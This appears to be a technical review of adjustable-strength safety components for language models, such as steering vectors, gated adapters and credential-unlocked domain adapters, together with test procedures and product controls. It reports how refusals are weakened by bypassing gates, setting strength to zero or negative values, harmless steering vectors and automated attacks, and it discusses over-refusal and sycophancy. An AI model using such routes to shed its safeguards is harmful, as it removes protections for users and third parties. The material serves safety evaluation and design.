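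The researchers trained the scoring network and the adapter together on about 260,000 requests, half of them harmful. The adapter learned only from the harmful ones, each paired with a refusal or another safe reply. They gave the scoring network extra training on pairs it confused, such as a harmless request with alarming words and a harmful one in innocent language. Without this extra training, the gated version of Gemma-2-2B refused 14.4% of harmless requests instead of 9.6%, and 3.25% of attacks succeeded instead of 0%.

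The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Version | HarmBench requests that succeed | Harmful XSTest requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.25% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 75.1 | 66.8 |
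| All weights tuned | 2.00% | 94.0% | 10.8% | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Adapter always on | 0.00% | 82.5% | 6.4% | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| Adapter gated | 0.50% | 92.5% | 4.8% | 73.5 | 63.6 |

The gate preserved most of the model's mathematical ability and reduced needless refusals compared with both kinds of permanent tuning. It didn't help with general knowledge, where the gated version scored lowest of the four. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the gated adapter refused 9.6% of harmless requests, against 4.4% with the adapter always on, so a gate doesn't always make a model less cautious.

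The refusal figures come from a search for standard opening phrases such as "I cannot". This may explain why the permanent adapter stopped every HarmBench request but seemed to refuse less than the original model on XSTest. The adapter's training included replies that redirect the user without such a phrase, and the search would count these as compliance.

Results on four Qwen2.5 models leave it unclear how much the gate contributes. In the 7-billion-weight model, the average risk score was only 0.24 higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones. In the 0.5-billion-weight model, the gap was 0.09, so the adapter ran at nearly the same average strength for both kinds of request. Yet the share of attacks that succeeded on the small model fell from 22.5% to 0.25%, and its mathematics score didn't fall. At least in the small model, the adapter itself seems to have learned to respond differently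 to different requests, a possibility raised in the section on adapters. The gate was better at ranking requests in larger models and may contribute more there.

Apple's classifier and CLEAR's risk score both keep the strength s within a safe range for end users, because rephrasing a request can lower s to 0 but can't make it negative.

### A written description of what is allowed

A gate that depends on a request's risk gives a nurse and a teenager the same answer to the same question. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) lets an organisation describe its needs in ordinary language. A game company might permit threats and bloody battle scenes but exclude severed limbs. The model receives this description before the user's request, and there is no numerical setting to adjust.

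Only authorised people, such as a company's own safety experts, can submit a description. The provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and returns an interface with the approved text built in. End users never get direct access to the adjustable model.

Current models don't follow such descriptions well without special training, so the researchers generated 122,000 training comparisons. They gave each possible answer a small penalty for every kind of risk the description allowed, a medium penalty for failing to answer, and a large one for every kind of risk the description prohibited. Suppose the penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3. If the description permits violence, a violent battle scene scores 0.1 and a refusal scores 1, so training favours the scene. If it prohibits violence, the same scene scores 3 and training favours the refusal.

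They then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,200 requests under eight descriptions. Three of the descriptions concerned weapons, drugs or sexual content, which they had left out of training. Each cell gives the result for familiar descriptions, then for unfamiliar ones.

| Version | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, no special training | 23.7% / 14.7% | 2.0% / 2.9% |
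| With special training | 52.0% / 42.8% | 5.2% / 8.0% |
| With special training and a self-check | 45.5% / 36.6% | 3.0% / 4.0% |

Training more than doubled both the useful answers and the answers that broke the rules. In the self-check, the same model reviewed each answer and replaced those it classified as unsafe with refusals. This removed about half of the violations and about an eighth of the useful answers. Human judges found a similar violation rate, 8.0%, on 200 requests written for five realistic organisations. All these figures are shares of every request in the test, including those that the description allowed, so the failure rate among requests that the model should have declined is probably higher.

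Violations were most common on requests that mixed allowed and prohibited content, where the model had to fulfil one part and leave out the other. Real users will probably send some requests like this.

### Adapters for approved domains

*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by keeping all the safety tuning in the main model and using each adapter to relax refusals in one professional domain. The provider stores the adapters on its own servers, checks a user's credentials and loads only the adapters the user is approved for. A vaccine researcher could then get answers about a virus isolate without also getting help with cyberattacks.

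Each adapter is also trained to match the original model's behaviour on requests outside its domain. The researchers tested the result on 590 expert-level questions about biological, chemical and computer security, and on general harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused.

| Approved domain | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
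| Chemical | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biological | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cyber | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The adapters unlocked the approved domains, but they also made the model refuse less often in others. With chemistry approved, the share of biological questions that the model didn't refuse rose from 6.7% to 24.8%. With cybersecurity approved, the share of general-harm questions it didn't refuse rose from 0.7% to 14.8%. An approval process that covers only the named domain would miss these increases.

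A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to give useful help. The model answered 54% of questions correctly in the approved domains, on average, and 7% in the two other expert domains. Tan and colleagues also counted refusals by keywords, which has the weaknesses already described. There is no similar accuracy figure for general harm, where the leak from cybersecurity was largest.

Leakage is worst between similar subjects, so the choice of training examples matters. An adapter that permitted hate speech reduced the refusal rate for disinformation requests from 98.9% to 85.7%. When the researchers left the specially chosen borderline examples out of training, the rate fell to 63.2%.

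The provider can combine adapters by adding them together. Five domains allow 32 combinations of permissions, and the provider needs only five adapters to serve them all. But their side effects can add up too. If each of N adapters changes a layer's output by at most ε on a request outside its domain, together they can change it by up to

N × ε

This is an upper limit because the changes may partly cancel. It applies to one step of the computation and can't be converted directly into a refusal rate. A provider should therefore test the combinations of adapters it sells as well as each adapter alone.

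An approved profile can also make a model stricter. Tan and colleagues used three of Zhang and colleagues' organisations, including a publisher for Arab readers that avoids topics such as alcohol and pork. Llama 2 7B declined 34.5% of the requests the publisher prohibited, and 86.2% with an adapter. With the adapter, it still answered every request the publisher allowed.

### What remains if someone bypasses the gate

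Someone who controls the software that runs a model can skip a classifier, fix a risk score at 0 or rewrite a safety description. That person could be someone who holds the weights, a careless engineer or an intruder on the provider's servers. The model that remains after such a change differs greatly from one design to another.

| Design | The bypass | What remains | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|
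| Added layer | Skip the layer | A chat model without the preference tuning | No published figure |
| Apple's gate | Keep s at 0 | Zephyr-7B, with no explicit safety training | The whole 93% reduction in the StrongREJECT score is lost |
| CLEAR | Keep s at 0 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its original safety training | 32.25% of HarmBench requests succeed, against 0.50% |
| Written description | Supply a permissive description | A model trained to follow it | No published figure |
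| PALETTE | Skip the credential check | A model that relaxes refusals wherever an adapter exists | Refuses 3–10% of questions in an approved expert domain |

With the added layer, users can already set the strength to 0, so there is no restriction to bypass. Zhu and colleagues did not change any of the original weights, and skipping the new layer restores the earlier model exactly. They tested conversation, knowledge and mathematics, so a developer can't tell from their results how the earlier model would handle harmful requests.

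Apple's gate preserves conversation so well because ordinary requests go to a model without safety tuning, which is also why a bypass does so much damage. CLEAR starts from a model with safety training, so about two thirds of the HarmBench requests still fail after a bypass. However, that training may already have reduced the model's ability, and the gate can't restore what was lost. In both designs, a person who controls the software could also choose a negative strength, which would probably do more harm than a strength of 0, though neither study measured this.

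When the setting is a written description, there is no separate component to remove, because the ability to follow the description is in the model's ordinary weights. After the special training, the model's average score on four general safety tests stayed at 98.7. But the model has also learned to produce risky content when a description allows it, and it can't check whether a provider approved the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on the provider to prevent users from accessing the description.

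PALETTE is the only one of these designs in which losing the component makes the model safer. If an adapter fails to load, the professional gets an unnecessary refusal and the public is no worse off. If Apple's component or CLEAR's adapter fails to load, the model keeps answering with less protection, and nobody may notice. PALETTE's risks come from the stored adapters and the credential check, which Tan and colleagues assume works and describe as an open problem. Someone who stole an adapter and had the matching model could use the adapter without approval.

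## Testing the whole range before release

Each value of s gives a slightly different model, and users can choose any of them, so the developer has to test the whole range. Settings for tone or format need testing too, because steering vectors and adapters made for harmless purposes have repeatedly weakened refusals.

### Harmless changes that weaken refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used harmless examples to make two vectors that a product team might well want. One made chat models less likely to refuse ordinary requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured format for software. The researchers then sent three models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. With the first vector, Llama-3-8B complied with 38.5% of the harmful requests, up from 2%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's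 compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

Both vectors also helped attackers. An automated attack that keeps rewording a request succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the other vector. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increase to the first few words of the response, which steering changes most. A model that does not open with a refusal tends to answer the request.

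Even steering a model in a random direction can make it comply with harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful prompts from ten categories. The first version reported that harmful compliance rose from 0% to 2–27%, depending on the model and prompt. The later conference version gives 1–13%, and finds that directions for harmless concepts are about as dangerous as random ones. No direction for a harmless concept worked on more than half of the prompts, and success on one prompt did little to predict success on another, so a developer who tests a new direction on ten harmful prompts can easily miss the damage.

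In a wider audit, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found no such link, so a cosine that suggests low risk does not justify skipping the test. A good result on another model does not justify skipping it either, because *SteeringSafety*, an evaluation framework, found that severe losses depend on the combination of steering method, model and safety measure.

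Adapters carry a similar risk. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for eight professional fields, including medicine and law. Harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. The starting models did not already refuse harmful requests, so the adapters had failed to add refusals rather than removed them. With instruction-tuned starting models, harmful requests still succeeded 54.1% of the time. The researchers also tested 14 public adapters, some deliberately unsafe, on 1,000 misuse prompts, and 49.2% of the answers were both harmful and coherent.

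### The test procedure

1. List the values each person can reach. In the first section's example, users can choose from 0.9 to 1 and operators from 0.7 to 1.2. Anyone who controls the software, including a weight holder, can reach any number. The list should also cover a component that fails to load, which has the same effect as s = 0.

2. Check that the number does what its label promises. With an adapter, the model's probabilities should match the untuned model's at s = 0 and the tuned model's at s = 1. At a small negative value, a familiar behaviour should usually move the opposite way. A few prompts are enough to catch a swapped sign or a scale that the software applies to both of the adapter's matrices.

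3. Sweep the range and beyond it. For the example, nine values would do: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. Those outside the advertised range show how much harm a failed limit could do. *LARA* (2026), which scales small modules added to a model's layers, shows why values above 1 need their own tests. Predictions changed smoothly between 0 and 1, but modules stacked across several layers overshot beyond 1.

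4. Measure four things at every value: harmful compliance, refusal of harmless requests, ability and coherence. The harmful requests should include disguised ones, and the ability tests should include long answers, because multiple-choice tests can miss incoherence. Any one measure can look good at the expense of another. Li and Kasneci, in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), edited a steering vector to restore refusals. Without limits on false refusals and on changes to the vector's intended effect, attacks succeeded slightly less often than before steering, but the rate of false refusals rose by 50 percentage points.

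5. Repeat the tests over several turns. Zhu and colleagues' model gave better first answers at high strength but worse replies to follow-ups, and an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages.

6. Repeat them with other adapters loaded. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging four sound adapters into Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K score from 70.7% to 60.3% and its score on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5%. A harder mathematics test barely changed, so one ability test is not enough. When one of the four adapters was defective, the GSM8K loss doubled.

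7. Try to get past the limit. On a hosted service, the tester sends values just outside the range, far outside it and below zero, as well as text and blanks, by every route that accepts requests. The server should reject each one with an error and record the attempt. A slider that stops at 0.9 on a web page is no protection if users can send requests without the page.

If a classifier sets the strength, it also needs retesting with other adapters loaded. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied fixed classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The classifiers made more errors after adapter training changed the model. The errors were largest after the shortest training, and safety-trained adapters caused more of them than a general one did. A developer therefore cannot assume that a classifier will stay accurate after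 a small update or one meant to improve safety.

### How many prompts to use

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 0.99%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 prompts is 5%. A test of 300 prompts with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For n prompts with no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3/n. Even a few failures raise the bound considerably.

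| Failures in 300 prompts | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Each bound covers one setting and one category of harm. Testing nine settings and ten categories with 300 prompts per combination takes 9 × 10 × 300 = 27,000 responses. That gives 90 bounds, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a few probably would be. To have 95% confidence in all 90 together, the developer can divide the 5% by 90, a method called the Bonferroni correction. But 300 prompts with no failures then bound the rate at 2.5% instead of 1%. A 1% bound takes 746 prompts per combination, or 67,140 responses in total. It makes sense to use most of them to test settings that users and operators can reach.

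Comparing two settings takes large samples as well. LickyArc's best setting gave 18.55% unsafe answers on 550 prompts, or 102 answers. A setting with 104 would score 18.91%. The standard error of each rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so nobody can tell these two apart. In a small extra test by Xiong and colleagues, JSON steering raised one attack's success rate from 10% to 14%, but on 50 prompts that is a rise from five successes to seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 5%, a developer needs nearly 600 prompts at each setting. Using the same prompts at both settings usually helps, because it removes differences in how hard the prompts are.

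These calculations assume independent prompts that resemble real use. Ten rewordings each of 30 requests give much less information than 300 separate requests. An attacker will also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Common mistakes in reading the results

Testing only s = 0 and s = 1 can give a wrong picture of the settings between and beyond them, because the effects don't always follow a straight line, as the sweep by Li and Kasneci shows. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for three traits, including accepting correction and seeking power. The table shows the change in the share of successful harmful requests, in percentage points relative to the unsteered model. AutoDAN is an automated method for disguising requests.

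| Strength s | Plain requests | Requests disguised by AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.3 | +23.6 |
| −1 | −0.4 | +12.7 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 1 | +8.0 | +14.3 |
| 1.5 | +24.4 | +29.9 |

Steering in either direction weakened the model's resistance to disguised requests. The damage was tiny at a strength of 0.5 but large at 1. A test with plain requests would have shown no problem with the negative settings. In the same study's two Qwen models, by contrast, most of the damage occurred at positive strengths.

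A vector that fails the test may be repairable. Li and Kasneci found a single direction within each vector that caused most of the harm. Removing that direction kept attack success within five percentage points of the unsteered rate at every strength they tested, and preserved most of the intended steering effect.

#### Choosing the strength on the test prompts

If a developer picks the best of several settings and reports its score on the prompts used to pick it, the score probably overstates how well that setting works. Suppose nine settings all have a true failure rate of 18.5%, and the developer tests each on its own 550 prompts. The lowest measured failure rate will be about 16% on average, just by luck. The developer should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results from another.

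*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) used a stricter rule for choosing adapter strengths. It tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with a 10% limit on regression, a measure of lost task performance. A strength qualified only if the upper confidence bound on regression stayed within the limit at that strength and every smaller one. The rule selected full strength for 17 of 24 adapters and a lower strength for the rest. One adapter still exceeded the limit on fresh problems, at 10.11%, so the final test remains necessary. For a safety component, the rule should work outwards from s = 1, accepting 0.8 only if 0.9 has also passed.

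#### Scoring gibberish and trusting one judge

Automated judges disagree about how to score the incoherent text that high strengths can produce. The judge that Korznikov and colleagues used counted incoherent answers as safe. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model gives criminals useful help, but it makes a broken model look well behaved. In another experiment, a guard model labelled 99.4% of incoherent answers unsafe, while a second judge rated none of 300 such answers harmful. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their judge a third category for answers that make no sense.

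Judges also disagree about readable text. Arazzi and colleagues scored the same answers from adapters on Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. The attack success rate was 61% and 67% by two trained classifiers, and 90% by a search for refusal phrases. A developer who switched judges between two settings could mistake a difference between the judges for an effect of s.

People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it labeled safe. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 answers that their judge had labeled harmful and found six mistakes, but checking only those answers cannot reveal harmful ones that the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 answers, all correctly, and people then find two harmful answers in a sample of 200 from the other 980. That suggests the judge missed about ten harmful answers in total, which would raise the rate from 2% to about 3%.

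### Inspecting an adapter that a user uploads

A service that accepts adapters from users may receive more than it can test fully. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) asked how much a host can learn from an adapter's weights without running the model. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some learned from good answers, some learned through DPO to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers, and some came from steering vectors without training. For most of them, Paul measured the size, shape and direction of the weight changes and used these measurements to train simple classifiers.

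When adapters were made by familiar methods, the classifiers perfectly separated healthy adapters from altered ones, and adapters trained to be harmful from those trained to be unhelpful. However, the test groups contained only two to five adapters of each kind.

The method failed on adapters made differently from those used for training. A classifier trained on the DPO adapters rated every steering-based adapter healthier than every DPO one, scoring 0.00, where guessing would score 0.50. The steering-based adapters produced only gibberish, which caused the 99.4% error described above, so it is unclear whether the classifier would also misrate working adapters of that kind.

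The classifier's score is less closely linked to behaviour. Across 24 adapters, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, mostly because it separated healthy adapters from altered ones. Adapters trained to be harmful complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Those trained to be unhelpful also looked altered, but they complied with only 15.3%. A warning from the classifier is therefore a reason to test an adapter, but it doesn't prove that the adapter is dangerous. All the adapters were deliberately constructed for one small model, and Paul did not test any with mixed aims.

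Inspecting the size and shape of BA also can't show whether an adapter has been reversed, because reversal changes the sign of every number in BA but leaves both measures the same. An uploader can also build any scale or sign into the file, so a server that limits s to between 0.9 and 1 doesn't limit what an uploaded adapter does. Inspection can help a host decide which adapters to test first, but an adapter should pass the behavioural tests before anyone else can use it.

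### A pass-or-fail table for reviewers

The numerical limits here are examples. A developer should set its own before testing begins, since it is tempting to relax a limit after seeing the results. A value is "reachable" if a user or operator can select it.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| List of values | Covers users, operators, staff, weight holders and a component that fails to load | Omits a person or a route |
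| Meaning of s | s = 0 and s = 1 match the reference models, and the sign is correct | Any mismatch |
| Direct harmful requests | Upper bound of 1% or less in every category at every reachable value | Any bound above 1% |
| Disguised harmful requests | Upper bound on the increase over s = 1 is 2 points or less | A larger increase remains possible |
| Harmless requests | Refusals at most 2 points above those at s = 1 | A larger rise at any reachable value |
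| Ability | Every score within 2 points of s = 1, including for long answers | A larger drop on any test |
| Coherence | At least 99% of answers make sense | Fewer do, or the judge has no category for gibberish |
| Several turns | The same limits hold throughout the conversation | The developer tested only first answers |
| Other adapters | The same limits hold for every combination on offer | The developer tested adapters only one at a time |
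| Values outside the range | Results on record, with a plan in case the limit fails | No results, or no plan |
| Server limit | Every invalid value produces an error | The server accepts or silently changes one |
| Choice of strength | Final results come from fresh prompts | The same prompts chose the strength |
| Judging | Two judges, plus human checks of answers marked safe and harmful | One automated judge alone |
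| Uploaded adapters | Each passes the behavioural tests | The host only inspects the weights |
| Later changes | The developer repeats the tests after any change to the model, component or range | The developer relies on old results |

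## Choosing what users may adjust

After testing what the setting does across its whole range, a developer decides which behaviours users may change, how far, and who needs permission. Existing products offer some precedents, although most of their controls do not scale a model's tuning.

### Controls in existing products

OpenAI added four controls to ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji use, and headings and lists to Less, Default or More. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes these settings as changing the model's style but not its capabilities. With warmth turned up, for example, a reply to a request for interview tips might begin "You've got this." The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the controls probably extend custom instructions,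 the saved text in which a user describes how ChatGPT should respond. If so, they work like requests in a prompt and don't change the strength of the alignment tuning.

Google's adjustable safety settings work outside the model. A developer who builds on Gemini can choose a blocking threshold for categories such as hate speech. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filter scores content for how likely it is to be harmful and, by default, how severe the harm would be. The threshold determines which scores lead to a block. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a video game whose dialogue needs more dangerous content than usual. Loosening the threshold lets more of the model's answers through but does not change what the model writes.

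These filters are off by default, which Google attributes to the safety of the model itself. On Google Cloud, this default applies from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. A developer who assumes the filters are on would unknowingly be relying on the model's own refusals. Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on, and developers cannot adjust them.

Image generation comes closest to a true strength setting. Sogni Labs' *Grain, bloom, and 23 other sliders* describes a hosted service with 25 community-made adapters for Krea 2, an image model. Each adapter has a strength slider, and 19 accept negative values. One adds film grain and mutes the colours, while negative strengths make the picture cleaner and more vivid. Eight others change faces and bodies, including intimate parts. The service also lists two controls labelled as filter bypasses, though they may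 not do what their labels say.

| Product | What the control changes | Range | Default | Who can move it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's tone controls | Style, probably through added instructions | Less, Default, More | Default | End user | Capabilities, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini's safety settings | A filter around the model | From off to blocking even low-scoring content | Off in current models | Developer | Protections against core harms, and the model's own refusals |
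| Sogni's film-grain adapter | The image model's weights | −2 to 2 | 1 | End user | The ends of the slider |
| Sogni's adapter for a polished, realistic look | The image model's weights | 0 to 2 | 0.8 | End user | The ends of the slider |

Only the two image adapters scale a component inside the model, and both apply a visual style. They are a precedent for letting users change a strength setting, but they provide no evidence about what range is safe for refusals.

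The other appearance sliders have different ranges, the narrowest being −1.2 to 1.2 and the widest −10 to 10, so the same number can make a large change with one adapter and a small one with another. A developer who offers several settings should rescale them so that 1 always means the intended strength.

Sogni's ranges also extend past the point where quality falls. With the realistic-look adapter, flat surfaces become patchy by a strength of 1.5, and fine texture smears at 2. This matters little for pictures, since a user can see the damage and move the slider back. A chatbot's user may not notice that the model has become more likely to agree with a mistake, so a chatbot developer has less reason to offer values that failed testing.

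### The arguments over user control

OpenAI argues for wide control on principle. It wants its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in that order of authority. It argues that if models instead chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern applies to an alignment component, because its training data contains particular people's judgements about what is rude, offensive or dangerous, and users in another country or profession may reasonably judge differently.

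A uniform setting also causes practical problems, mostly for people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as the nurse in Anthropic's example who asks about overdoses. These problems can be large. For example, one of Liang and colleagues' models scored well for harmlessness but refused 70% of harmless questions. Some people want more caution than the default, like the publisher in the PALETTE experiments that avoids the topics of alcohol and pork. A developer can provide that extra caution without weakening any safeguards.

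OpenAI has had difficulty finding one tone that suits everybody. ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025) reports that the company withdrew an update for being "too sycophantic" and later made GPT-5 warmer because users complained that it felt cold. Separate tone controls are a sensible response to complaints in both directions.

There is also a commercial argument. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's expectation that developers who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". This may be true of needless restrictions, but competition gives a developer little reason to protect people who are not customers, and it can reward flattering users as easily as helping them.

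The case for limits is strongest where a setting can harm third parties. If a user turns down an image model's safety tuning to make a fake nude of a classmate, the harm falls on the classmate, who never accepted the risk, so respect for the user's autonomy does not justify the setting. The same reasoning applies to help with weapons or fraud.

Informed choice is a weaker justification for letting users change the setting when some of them are children. A child may use a parent's account after the parent has lowered the setting, or may claim to be an adult. The developer therefore has to choose limits that are acceptable for the people who will use the product, including some it was not intended for.

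A similar problem can arise when one adult's circumstances change. Someone who finds medication warnings tiresome may freely lower the model's caution in a good month and still have it lowered during a crisis. This is a reason to exclude responses to signs of immediate danger from the setting, and to let other relaxed settings expire.

People may also choose a flattering setting against their own interests. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often scored agreeing with a user's error higher than correcting it. A user who compares answers and keeps the more pleasing one could also end up favoring agreement over correction. Someone who judged Zhu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B by its first answers would choose a strength that made its follow-up answers worse.

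Neither result comes from observing people use a strength setting, so the results show that the danger is plausible but not how large it is. The harm also falls mainly on the person choosing the setting, which is a reason to prefer clear labels and a sensible default over a prohibition, at least for adults. Harm to others can justify a limit that no user can change.

### Adjustable defaults within fixed limits

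OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with this tension by separating fixed rules from defaults that people can change. Most guidelines in an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec were adjustable defaults, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency and harm minimisation, and kept firm limits on what instructions can change.

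According to Maginative, developers can change the model's stance on a topic and even override its default objectivity, but intentional deception breaks OpenAI's usage policies. This suggests that an operator who changes a strength setting should tell users. It is also a reason not to offer honesty as an adjustable trait, or any other trait whose adjustment accidentally changes honesty, as happened with Liang and colleagues' counselling vector.

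Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, Claude should apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock behaviour than to requests for more caution. Claude should also point people to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever an operator instructs, which protects users from a setting that somebody else chose.

Both companies' limits concern particular kinds of content or conduct, which makes them hard to reproduce with a single number. If one component carries all the safety tuning, lowering s for a pharmacist's questions about dosage also lowers it for questions about bombs. To keep refusals about bombs fixed, the developer has to put them elsewhere, such as in a separate component whose strength stays at 1, in the main weights, or in a filter that users cannot change. A developer who wants adjustable defaults within fixed limits therefore has to separate the two before training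 the component.

### Design choices

#### Separate style from safety

Users should be able to get shorter or friendlier answers without changing the safety setting. There is good evidence for keeping the two separate, because combining components also combines their effects. Even the vectors that Liang and colleagues built separately for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped.

However, Xiong and colleagues found that even a formatting vector can weaken refusals, so separate labels are not enough. A developer should also run the refusal tests at every style setting, or make style changes through instructions, as ChatGPT probably does, and test those instructions.

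#### Choose a lower limit for each component

Negative values can be useful for film grain or length of reasoning. In a component that carries safety tuning, they have no legitimate use that would justify the risk, which both the probability formula and LickyArc's reversed vector illustrate.

A strength limit of zero may still be far too low for safety. The table extends the invented example from the section on probabilities to strengths that a developer might choose as a limit.

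| Lowest strength on offer | Harmful request answered in full |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 40.0% |

In this example, a strength limit of 0.7 triples the rate of compliance, though it looks cautious on a slider. The real curve will differ, so a developer should choose a maximum measured rate of harm and then find the strength that meets it. The server must enforce that strength as the limit.

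#### Offer a few positions instead of a continuous range

ChatGPT's controls have three positions each, so four controls give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Testing each combination on 300 prompts in each of ten categories of harm would take 243,000 responses, which is a lot but feasible with automated tests. Sogni lets users combine up to eight adapters. Choosing eight from 25 gives 1,081,575 combinations, more than any developer could test, and that doesn't count the different strengths each adapter can be set to.

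A control with fewer positions gives users less precision, but the extra precision has little value if users can't tell answers at 0.88 from answers at 0.9. A developer can also withdraw one faulty position without redesigning the control.

#### Require authorisation to reduce caution

End users can reasonably be allowed to ask for more caution within the tested range. Permission to reduce caution should come from someone who knows where the model is being used and is accountable for that use, such as a hospital that has checked its staff's credentials. This follows Anthropic's practice of treating requests for more caution differently from requests for less. Google likewise gives control of its filter settings to developers, who are responsible for the products they build.

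Research supports the technical side of this arrangement better than the administrative side. PALETTE's adapters relaxed refusals in approved domains, with some leakage into others, but the paper leaves the problem of checking credentials unsolved. A developer who adopts this design needs ways to verify professional status, withdraw approval and deal with shared accounts, and needs to test them separately.

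Raising the strength can cause needless refusals, and in LickyArc's repair experiment it also produced more unsafe answers. The "Stricter" option should therefore use a strength that passed the tests, which may not be the highest one.

#### Label both ends and the side effects

A component's file does not record what its positive end does, so the interface has to tell the user. Sogni, for example, labels the ends of its film-grain slider "Clean & Saturated" and "Grainy & Muted". It also warns that an adapter may change a picture's composition, and sometimes the face, along with the quality the user meant to adjust.

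An alignment setting likewise needs a label that describes behaviour. "Caution: 0.8" means nothing to most people. A better label might read "Answers more questions about medicines; gives fewer warnings", followed by any loss of accuracy found in testing. Sogni's example shows that such labels are practical, but not that they help users choose better. A developer can test this easily by showing people the label and asking them to predict how the answers will change.

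#### Let relaxed settings expire

ChatGPT applies a change of style to the current chat and to new ones. This is convenient for tone, but a setting that reduces caution should return to the default after a session or a fixed period, because a lasting change would create the problems already described with shared accounts and users in crisis.

The experimental support for making settings expire is indirect. Zhu and colleagues found that a good value can stop being good within one conversation, but they measured quality rather than safety. The argument for expiry depends more on how much harm each kind of error can do. A professional whose setting lapses loses a few seconds, but a child who inherits the setting could be harmed much more seriously.

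A developer should also reset the setting when the model or the component changes, because the user would see the same number even though its effect might have changed.

#### Keep records of changes

A useful record of a change contains the old and new values, who made the change and when, and the versions of the model and component in use. An operator who receives a complaint can then reproduce the conditions and check whether the fault also occurs at s = 1. The record need not include the whole conversation, which may contain medical or other private details.

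According to Google Cloud, the Off option for its filters returns no filter metadata. Operators who rely on these filters would then have no scores to log and would need their own monitoring. The European Union has also recently given operators a legal reason to track misuse.

### What the EU ban on "nudification" means for an operator

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers child sexual abuse material. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had argued for such a ban because criminal laws on sexual deepfakes vary widely between member states and a ban in the AI Act would hold the companies behind the systems accountable.

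The rules for a provider, which puts a system on the market or into service, differ from those for a deployer, which uses one. An operator that offers an image service under its own name will generally be a provider. The ban can apply to it if producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose. It can also apply if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

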